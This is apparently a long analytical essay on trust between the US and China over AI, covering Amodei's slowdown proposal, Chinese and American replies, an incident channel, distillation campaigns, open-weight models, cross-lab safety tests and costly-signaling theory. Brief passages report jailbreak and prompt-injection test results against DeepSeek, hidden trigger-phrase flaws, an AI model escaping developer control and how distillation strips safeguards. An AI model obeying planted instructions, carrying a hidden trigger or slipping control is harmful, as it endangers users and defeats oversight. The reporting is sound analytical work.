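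The same report sets out four levels of agreement that Amodei thought the two countries might reach.

| Level | What both sides would accept | Amodei's view of the chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Good, because such an attack would hurt everyone |
| 2 | Tests for major risks before a model's release | A global standards body is feasible, but a secret military model would be hard to detect |
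| 3 | A speed limit on AI that improves AI | Difficult, though not impossible |
| 4 | A general slowdown or pause | Worth proposing, but unlikely soon |

He wanted any agreement to be either almost impossible to cheat on or so limited that cheating could not threaten a country's survival. He also wanted it to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, at least in the near term. He thought the chip restrictions would make a deal more likely by giving democracies more leverage, though he recognised that some readers would think they made cooperation harder.

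### The replies from Beijing

China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan remarks that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. The White House rejected the proposed slowdown, but its policy on chips was closer to the essay. Washington already restricted China's access to American chips, and in November it also restricted Chinese companies' use of them in other countries, as Amodei had asked.

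The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet ten days later, with AI on the agenda, so Chinese diplomats had more reason to be restrained than the commerce ministry, which deals with the export controls.

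Global Times, a state-run tabloid, responded most harshly. Its editorial said that Amodei's essay looked like a statement about global safety but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that Global Times also warned that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of the technology, so even the editorial accepted that the danger Amodei described was real.

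The scholars Global Times interviewed focused on the contradiction in the proposal. Xiang Ligang, who had scoffed at the H20 offer a year earlier, said Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation while advocating restrictions to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. People's Daily Online expressed the same suspicion of a commercial motive in its headline, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that an AI company stops being an ordinary business once people describe its product as deciding national security and the future of civilisation.

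Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of Global Times, believes that Amodei really does want to reduce the danger from AI. But in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to make the frontier slowdown a cage for China's AI"), he argues that Amodei also wants to hold China back, and notes that Amodei says so openly. Hu thinks AI is still embedded in geopolitics rather than the other way round, so Chinese readers should ask what Washington could do with a slowdown, whatever Amodei intends.

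The most developed version of the trap argument is in *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), a commentary republished by Huxiu. The title compares American calls for an AI slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. According to the commentary, a joint slowdown would depend on model tests, monitoring of compute and outside verification. American companies already have standards for these, which could become the template for international rules and limit how fast China could catch up. If China refused to take part, others could accuse it of shirking its responsibility for global safety.

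This is a stronger argument than the editorial's because it explains how accepting would hurt China. The chip restrictions would weaken China whether or not it joined a slowdown, so they are not strictly a trap. Rules written around American practice would be a trap if someone intended them to be. But whether China would be bound by American standards depends on who writes the rules, and Amodei's essay left that largely open. China could have asked for an equal say in writing them.

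Huxiu also examines the companies' finances. Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud technology over ten years and was preparing a public share sale. It could not afford a fall in demand for AI, but a longer gap between new models would give it more time to earn money from existing ones. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed the slowdown. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was under similar pressure to recover enormous investments, and Musk had a company that needed time to catch up. These motives are plausible, and they make the endorsements weaker evidence of public spirit. But a company can profit from a precaution that is also necessary, so the motives do not show that the danger is invented.

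### The replies from Washington

President Trump rejected the slowdown the day after the essay appeared. He said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought laboratories should be accountable for what they create but agreed that staying ahead was important.

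Amodei shared much of this outlook. He approvingly cited Bessent on the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead, and he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" for his plan was that China might not slow down too. His plan limited the slowdown to the size of the American lead, partly to answer that objection. The limit did not satisfy the president, who saw no danger that justified slowing down.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, suspected a different trap, in which leading AI companies use safety rules to hold back smaller competitors. Guancha's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title complains that Americans drag China into every argument about AI, quotes him as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they really thought their models were dangerous. According to Huxiu, he also told them not to pretend they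 needed antitrust law suspended to form a cartel. The two companies could easily afford expensive safety requirements that a start-up would struggle to meet.

Beijing thought the proposal would hold China back, while American opponents thought it would let China win. Both fears are reasonable if the other side fails to do its part. Beijing imagined Washington enforcing the chip restrictions while American companies kept racing and pretended to be cautious. Trump and Johnson imagined American companies slowing down while Chinese ones did not. Each side could have these fears without thinking the proposal itself was unfair, as long as it doubted that the other would carry out the part that burdened it.

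Some Chinese commentators saw no real conflict between American technology companies calling for an AI slowdown and officials refusing one. Experts told Global Times that both groups aimed to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, added that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to do so while it continued developing AI.

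Ma's prediction is fair, and anyone can compare it with what the companies do. The claim of a shared aim is harder to defend. If Americans who propose a slowdown and Americans who refuse one both want containment, then an observer can learn nothing about American intentions from either position. John Foster Dulles reasoned about Soviet concessions in much the same way. The narrower claim that both camps want the United States to stay ahead is easier to defend, because both say so. That is good evidence about chips but poor evidence about whether Amodei would keep an agreement to slow down.

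### What the chip request did to the offer

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty. If Washington wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting Chinese access to compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Bayes's rule, from the section on rational suspicion, gives a rough idea of how much trust is lost when a proposed slowdown comes with chip restrictions. Suppose a Chinese official starts with trust of 0.3, meaning a 30% chance that the American making the proposal is sincere. A sincere American who fears cheating might attach the restrictions as insurance, say with probability 0.6. One who mainly wants to hold China back would almost always attach them, say with probability 0.9. The proposal should then lower the official's trust to 0.22. Suppose also that a sincere American would have proposed a slowdown without new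 restrictions with probability 0.3, and an insincere one with probability 0.05. That proposal would have raised trust to 0.72, above the 0.625 needed in the earlier example.

The second result makes the real situation look better than it was. The United States already had export controls on chips, so an American who said nothing about chips could have been relying on the government to keep those controls. A proposal to relax some of them would have been far more persuasive, but it would also have destroyed Amodei's case at home, where he needed to show that a slowdown would not help China.

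Amodei claims that the chip restrictions could make China more willing to negotiate. Such pressure can work when the other side can end it by agreeing, as with the sanctions on Iran before the 2015 nuclear agreement. But Amodei did not offer to lift the restrictions if China slowed down. He wanted to keep the American lead under any near-term agreement, so China would still have been without the chips after signing.

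Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, assumes that Beijing will not accept a deal that fixes it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington should threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. Such a threat is unfriendly, but it gives Beijing something in return for agreeing, and a Chinese official might find it easier to believe than an appeal to shared safety from a company that wants restrictions anyway.

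Amodei's comparison of his speed limit to SALT also weakens his case. He chose SALT, the American-Soviet negotiations that limited long-range missiles in 1972, because the limits reduced the possible destruction while leaving each side able to deter the other. But Moscow agreed to them once it had roughly caught up, when it had more land-based missiles than the United States. Amodei was inviting China to accept a limit while it was behind, along with measures to keep it behind. Molotov objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds in 1946.

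Even a slowdown that applied equally to both countries would favor the leader. If a Chinese laboratory is six months behind and both sides work at half speed, it will need a year to reach the American laboratory's current level. A laboratory that had been catching up would lose the most. China would still gain if the slowdown prevented a disaster, but that matters only to officials who think a disaster is likely.

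Amodei's tone probably did some harm as well. In a 2026 letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a freelance policy adviser wrote that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had described it as authoritarian and a grave danger. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate against a common threat. But governments have often negotiated with people who insulted them, and politer language would not have changed the chip request. Anthropic had also taken the same position in May, when it wrote in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

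Some American advocates of a slowdown want the United States to pause before negotiating. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) proposes a pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then a very determined effort to negotiate. If Beijing still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown by democracies alone cannot be enough. The pause would be a costly signal in Kydd's sense. It would also carry the risk Montgomery described, because the danger of such a concession is what makes it convincing.

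At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay in which, by Lifland's account, he says little about international coordination and calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. By then Washington had adopted one of the restrictions he had asked for but refused the slowdown. A Chinese reader who predicted in September that only the restrictions would survive had so far been right.

### Pretexts and broken promises

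Beijing argues that American calls for AI safety are a pretext for containment, and that whoever defines safe AI can write rules to suit its own companies. The first argument fits the American officials who justify chip controls on security grounds. It is a weaker fit for the people most worried about losing control of AI, since several of them want American companies to stop too, which no one eager to beat China would ask for.

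Chinese officials also have safety worries. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for China to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI risks, according to ABC News. Xi has promoted a global framework for governing AI, aimed especially at developing countries and linked to Chinese leadership in open-source AI. Americans can fairly suspect that this framework is a way for China to write the rules, just as Chinese commentators suspect that American standards are a way for the United States to do so.

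American sceptics argue that an agreement would bind only the side that kept it. Their best evidence is probably the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing Beijing of breaking the promise. The sceptics also argue that cheating would be easier in China, where employees and journalists have less freedom to expose it. An American laboratory that secretly broke a pause would risk exposure by its own researchers, some of whom have recently resigned in public.

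The argument that a rival would cheat is strongest against a general pause, because a country that cheated might gain a decisive advantage before anyone noticed. Amodei accepts the argument in that case, so he thinks a pause is unlikely soon. The argument is weak against agreements where cheating gains little. It also applies to the United States, which abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 even though international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. A Chinese negotiator could conclude that the United States will keep an agreement only until the next election.

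### What the two governments managed to agree

American and Chinese officials first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. Neither side could resolve the other's complaint, because the American delegation was not there to bargain over chips and Chinese diplomats were unlikely to concede that their government misused AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second meeting. That November, President Biden and President Xi did agree that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but Biden left office two months later.

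In May 2026 the two governments agreed to resume official talks. They were planning to discuss the risks of frontier AI in mid-September, within days of the essay. By the end of that month they had agreed on the incident channel, and Bessent expected them to compare safety tests as well. In November the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions extended the 2024 promise.

All of these measures fall at or below the lower levels of Amodei's table. The military promise limits one dangerous use, and comparing tests is a small part of his second level. The incident channel resembles his fallback idea that governments unable to reach a formal agreement could at least share information about self-improving and misbehaving AI.

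Unlike a slowdown, the channel did not require anybody to move first or stop doing anything, and it left the American lead and the export controls as they were. Trump could accept it while refusing new guardrails, and Xi could accept it without endorsing American standards. Because the two governments had worked it out between themselves, Beijing also did not have to wonder whether it was a competitor's commercial strategy.

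The incident channel also needed very little trust. Suppose a working channel is worth 1 to a government and a false or missing alert is worth −0.25. The government should then join if it thinks the other side is more than 20% likely to be sincere. In the earlier example of a slowdown that could make a government lose the whole race, the threshold was 94%. Two governments that deeply distrust each other can therefore both be right to accept an incident channel and refuse a pause.

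An agreed channel can still fail when someone needs it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI accident would add a difficulty because it would probably happen inside a company. If something like the Hugging Face attack happened again, Washington would have to hear about it from the company, decide it was serious enough to report, and then admit to Beijing that an American model had escaped its developer's control.

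## Are offers of model access and open models taken at face value?

The incident channel lets Washington and Beijing warn each other about AI without giving anyone access to a model. In other offers, developers sell access to their models, publish them for anyone to download, or let a competitor test them. Someone has suspected a hidden motive in each case.

### Why selling access can mean losing the model

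A competitor can copy a model through distillation even if the model stays on its developer's servers and customers receive only its answers. The competitor sends the model a very large number of tasks, saves the replies and trains its own model to write similar ones. Replies are most useful when they include the *reasoning trace*, the working a model writes out before it answers, because the new model then learns how to reach an answer.

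A copy can also gain abilities that nobody asked about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own distillation research, a weaker model improved at dangerous biology or hacking tasks even when the saved replies it was trained on hardly mentioned those subjects. The safeguards that make Claude, Anthropic's model, refuse dangerous requests do not carry over to the copy.

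In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms headquartered in China from using its services, wherever they operate. Anthropic argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that subsidiaries abroad could use Claude to build military tools or distil it to compete with American firms. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss of revenue in the hundreds of millions. The decision was therefore costly, but it also protected Anthropic's product from competitors, so it is hard to say how much principle motivated it.

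The ban did not keep Chinese developers out. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from some 3,500 accounts. That peak averages roughly 850 exchanges a day per account, far more than a person would send but not unusual for a company that runs coding agents, which probably makes such accounts harder to spot.

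On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six companies. They described "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies considered distillation the core of how these companies build models. They also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs left out data it had obtained through distillation.

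Five of the six companies were also on Anthropic's list, but the two lists are not independent because Anthropic passes its findings to the authorities. Counts of exchanges measure how much a company collected, but not how much its models improved as a result. The agencies thought the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them.

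China's commerce ministry answered the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique in common use, including by American companies, some of which had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, so the dispute is about permission. A company deceives nobody when it trains on the output of a published model under a licence that allows it. The ministry did not address the false identities and stolen credit cards that Anthropic had described.

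Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that copied abilities might not last because American developers were getting better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). There is some evidence for this. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, after the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which they thought were less well protected. Anthropic saw no attempts on its Mythos models, which it does not sell to the general public. American developers thus have a reason not to sell their best models, even to customers who have done nothing wrong.

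### What the developer learns about its customers

A customer takes a risk too, because the developer receives everything the customer sends. When Anthropic made its accusations in September, it also reported that Moonshot had been secretly forwarding requests meant for its own Kimi model to Claude and showing customers Claude's replies. Anthropic received almost 300,000 of these requests in one ten-day period. It reported that DeepSeek had done something similar with some of its users.

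These customers thought they were using a Chinese model, and some of what they sent was sensitive. One user, whom Anthropic judged probably linked to the Chinese army, submitted surveillance data on a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another exposed working login details for a Russian government database. Anthropic says it shares intelligence from such cases with the authorities where appropriate. A Chinese official who had worried that an American developer would read its customers' requests could now cite Anthropic's own account as evidence.

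According to The Next Web, the American agencies suggested that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to find out. Any Chinese company that uses an American model now has to consider that possibility, even if it has never distilled anything.

### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids these problems. Chinese officials present their country's open models as generosity. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang offered to work with other countries on open-source AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*. The commerce ministry said in its reply on distillation that American companies were welcome to use Chinese models too.

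Washington sees China's open models as a bid for influence. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan said open models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research, and that the United States should encourage more of its own. American officials were crediting Chinese models with the kind of influence they wanted for American ones. In the spring of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*, the State Department told its diplomats to raise Chinese companies' alleged extraction of American models with other governments. If the accusations are right, part of what Chinese companies give away came from American models.

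Depending on a rival's open models is less dangerous than depending on its chips, because a downloaded model does not wear out. But Alibaba could keep the next version of its Qwen models private, or the Chinese government could tell it to.

Security is a more serious worry. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common *jailbreak*, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey hostile instructions planted to divert them from their task. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times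 as often as the American models did.

The office answers to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who had spoken of getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology and who presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But anyone can check the tests, because DeepSeek has published its weights. The findings are evidence of weak protection and Chinese censorship, neither of which requires a plan to harm foreign users. A deliberately hidden flaw would be harder to find, since it might appear only in response to one particular phrase. The British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was reassuring in one respect, because it found the model much worse at cyberattacks than its American rivals, which makes it less useful to criminals who download it.

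Many organisations use the models anyway. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. Singapore's national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen that year. These users need not have taken China's generosity at face value. A company that can test a model, run it in isolation and replace it within weeks has little to lose, so it needs little trust. The operator of a power grid has far more to lose and should want to be almost certain that the model is safe. Washington's warnings are therefore more persuasive for an army or a power company than for a company like Airbnb.

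Free access to a hosted model differs from an open release because the developer sees what its users do. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered, and then extended, a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to collect foreign developers' conversations and run them through Claude for training data. Its evidence is that most of the activity on Claude began just as the trial was ending. But Xiaomi might have gathered the conversations for ordinary reasons and only then found this use for them, so the timing doesn't establish what it intended at the start.

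### An organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai

China also offers a place to discuss AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

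CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, described the plan as a response to poorer countries' calls for a fairer share of the benefits of AI. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) linked it to Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards and infrastructure. Both descriptions can be true, because a government that wants other countries to adopt its standards has good reason to help them.

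China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts a Chinese approach to governing AI, based on open models and development, with an American one based on export controls. The contrast flatters Beijing because it leaves out China's own interest in the arrangement, but it helps explain WAICO's membership. Countries with few chips and no frontier laboratory gain little from American controls, and they can join WAICO without giving up access to American products.

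The United States would see membership very differently. WAICO is open to all states but stands outside the United Nations system, and its permanent headquarters will be in Shanghai. When SESEC described the organisation, it was still settling its leadership and governance, so it was unclear whether it would bind its members to anything. The suspicion that China will write WAICO's rules remains untested, and a useful test will be whether members can adopt a standard that Chinese companies dislike.

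### Two American competitors test each other

Companies in the same country are protected by courts and contracts, and a company that loses a commercial race does not lose its security. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*. Publishing at the same time gave each company some protection, since neither could publicise the other's weaknesses without having its own publicised too.

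OpenAI (2025) explains that it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, and that it and Anthropic each relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. This access didn't require either company to share its weights or training methods.

Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found none of the models seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than OpenAI's o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the time, while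 OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up.

OpenAI warned readers against treating the results as a ranking. For example, it had found the prompts for one test by attacking its own models, so Claude's strong result on them was partly to be expected. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, so the weaknesses Anthropic reported were in older models and hurt OpenAI less than they would have in June.

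Between the tests and their publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the release of GPT-5, and that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI said it was comparing the models, as is standard in the industry. It called the decision disappointing, according to The American Bazaar, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

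Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests, and both companies said the dispute had nothing to do with their joint exercise, according to Techzine. The exception is sensible but hard to enforce. OpenAI had been comparing the models' coding and writing as well as their safety, and a company can use evidence that a competitor's model is better at coding to decide what to improve in its own.

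Anthropic announced no such exception for Chinese-controlled companies, so Chinese researchers who want to test Claude for dangerous behaviour must ask for special permission or break the rules. American officials can test DeepSeek's published models whenever they like. This difference lends some support to the commerce ministry's complaint of double standards, though that complaint was about distillation.

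OpenAI described the exchange as a pilot, and according to Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said such collaboration was becoming more important. The companies have since focused more on other arrangements. Amodei's slowdown proposal of September 2026 would give employee-level access to outside evaluators rather than to competitors. Anthropic also shares evidence of distillation with other AI companies, an easy arrangement to agree on because they all lose when someone copies their models.

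### Do safety rules shut out competitors?

*Regulatory capture* occurs when rules that should protect the public end up serving an industry or its biggest firms. David Sacks accused Anthropic of it in October 2025, blaming the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups, and later saw the same motive in the slowdown proposal. A month after his accusation, Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out with Claude, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company was using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. China's commerce ministry made a related charge, that American accusations about distillation were an attempt to suppress competition, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

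Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported exempting smaller firms from SB 53, California's AI safety law. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, since a company trying to crush small competitors would not support exempting them.

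It is a weaker answer to LeCun. A company that keeps its models on its own servers can easily follow a rule that requires developers to monitor users or switch off a dangerous model, but a company that has published its weights cannot, however small it is. Anthropic sells hosted access and competes with cheap open models, so it would gain from such a rule. It may also be right that developers should be able to switch off a dangerous model.

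### What an irrevocable release proves

Each form of access would also suit a company or government with bad intentions.

| Form of access | Can the giver withdraw it? | What the giver learns | What an insincere giver gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Yes, at any time | Every request | Revenue, and knowledge of its customers |
| Open-weight model | No, though it can withhold the next version | Nothing, if the user runs the model | Wide adoption, and lower prices for its rivals |
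| Tests by a competitor | Yes | Which weaknesses the competitor looks for | A reputation for openness |

The open-weight release is the only one of these offers that nobody can take back. In the Cold War cases, concessions that a government couldn't reverse tended to be better evidence of good faith than ones it could. But destroying missiles weakened the Soviet Union, while publishing a model can strengthen a company that is behind. Foreign programmers write software for the model, which saves the developer work. Users run it on their own chips, which suits Chinese companies that are short of compute. A good free model also forces OpenAI and Anthropic to charge less.

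Suppose a sincere developer in second place would publish its best model with probability 0.8, and one that only wanted to weaken the leader would do so with probability 0.7. An observer who initially gave the developer a 0.3 chance of being sincere should raise that only to 0.33 after the release. The release reduces the user's risk much more than it reveals the developer's motives, so using Chinese models while distrusting Chinese intentions is consistent.

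Publishing a model would be stronger evidence from a developer in the lead, because it would be giving competitors its advantage. American developers mostly don't do this, and their refusal is ambiguous too. It protects their revenue, but a developer that sincerely feared misuse would also refuse to publish a model that could break into computer networks.

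## What could a sincere rival do that a deceiver would not?

Publishing a model is weak evidence that a developer that is behind is sincere, because a deceiver in its position would publish one too. Political scientists studying threats of war worked out the main ways to send a signal that a deceiver would not find worth sending, and since 2023 several researchers have tried to adapt them to AI.

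### Four ways to make a signal costly

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. A leader *ties hands* by arranging to suffer later if he breaks his word. He might promise on television to defend an ally, knowing that voters will punish him if he backs down. If he keeps the promise, he loses nothing. A leader *sinks costs* by spending resources at once that he can't recover whatever he does next, as when he mobilises troops in a crisis. In Fearon's model, no leader bluffs with either kind of signal, and leaders do better on average by tying hands, although this also makes war more likely.

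Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts these signals by whether the sender pays now or later and whether the amount depends on what it does next. This gives four kinds of signal, including two new ones. *Installment costs* fall due later whatever the sender does. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host, the construction is a sunk cost and the yearly upkeep is an installment cost. With *reducible costs*, the sender pays at once but recovers some or all of the cost by keeping its word. A government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters benefits from them only if it fights, so the shelters make the threat more believable. A tenant's deposit supports a peaceful promise in the same way.

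Quek tested all four in an online survey of 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Respondents read about a country that threatened war over some territory and attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a ten-point scale, to the threat. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Rating with no cost | Rating with a low cost | Rating with a high cost |
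|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low costs helped only when the sender could recover them. Otherwise, a low-cost signal was no better than one with no cost, perhaps because a small cost suggests weak commitment. The no-cost ratings should have been equal, since the country's situation was the same in every version, but they ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone evidently had a large effect on the ratings, so comparisons between rows don't mean much.

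### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

The people in this experiment were judging threats. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that promises of good behaviour are usually harder to make credible. A government that really will fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on fighting, because it won't back down. But a government that means well often does lose something by showing it. For example, cutting its army to calm one neighbour also leaves it weaker against all the others. Honest governments therefore hesitate, or make only small gestures that a deceiver can copy.

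Tying hands by making a public promise also works less well, because voters seldom punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival they dislike. In experiments that Yoder reviews, audiences punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all.

A country that is gaining power is especially hard to believe, since it has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough not to. China cooperated with American-led institutions in the early 2000s, but a China with hostile plans would have done the same to avoid opposition while it grew. In AI, the United States is the country whose power might suddenly jump, so Beijing has the same difficulty interpreting American restraint.

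Yoder adds that a rival may not know which issue a friendly act concerns. In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement might show that both governments want to reduce the dangers of AI in general, or only that neither had planned to hand that decision to a machine.

### An early list for AI

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples of tying hands included public pledges to test models, and its examples of sunk costs included testing laboratories and licensing rules. Accounting for how data centres use their chips would be an installment cost, because someone has to keep paying for it. Investment in models that people can interpret would be a reducible cost, since it might pay off later.

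It also studied three areas where actors were already sending signals: military AI, American support for "democratic AI", and companies' decisions about releasing language models. Some of those signals had unintended drawbacks for the sender. For example, the United States risked charges of hypocrisy and trouble with partners that did not share its values when it promoted democratic AI.

A deceiver could easily adopt most items on the list. A testing laboratory and an interpretable model are both useful to a country that plans to win the race. The country recoups its investment in interpretability by getting a better model, whether or not it keeps its promises. CSET was mainly trying to prevent misunderstanding and accidental escalation, and modest signals may be enough for that, but a government that fears domination would need much stronger ones.

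### A leader that could dominate its rival

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suppose that the United States is close to AI that could give it a decisive strategic advantage. They ask how it could convince a rival that it would not use that advantage to destroy the rival's independence, which they call *trampling*. They doubt that such an advantage is likely, but fear of it could still lead a rival to start a war to prevent it.

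The model is a game between a leader and a rival. Only the leader knows at the start whether it is a security seeker or an exploiter ("restrained" or "aggressive" in the paper's terms), and it chooses how costly a signal to send. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains its advantage and then either tramples the rival or holds back.

Each side loses c in an early war. A rival that is trampled loses V_B, which is more than c. An exploiter gains V_D from trampling, while a security seeker gains nothing. If there is neither war nor trampling, both sides get 0, apart from any loss from the signal, which is m.

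Suppose that the rival loses 4 (c) if it attacks. If it waits, it loses 20 (V_B) if the leader is an exploiter and nothing otherwise. The rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the leader is an exploiter. If the leader sends no signal, the rival expects to lose 0.3 × 20 = 6 by waiting and 4 by attacking, so it attacks. It would wait only if it put the chance at 20 percent or less, which is c divided by V_B.

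Suppose the leader commits to a penalty of 12 that applies only if it tramples the rival. An exploiter would then get 10 − 12 = −2 from trampling and 0 from holding back, so it would hold back. The rival can work this out, so it waits. It has learned nothing about the leader's motives, because an exploiter would accept the same penalty to avoid a war, but it no longer needs to know them. If the penalty is only 6, an exploiter still gains 4 by trampling, so the rival attacks. The signal works when the penalty, m, is at least as large as the exploiter's gain from trampling before the penalty, V_D.

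The table shows what an exploiter would receive under each mechanism if the signal cost 12.

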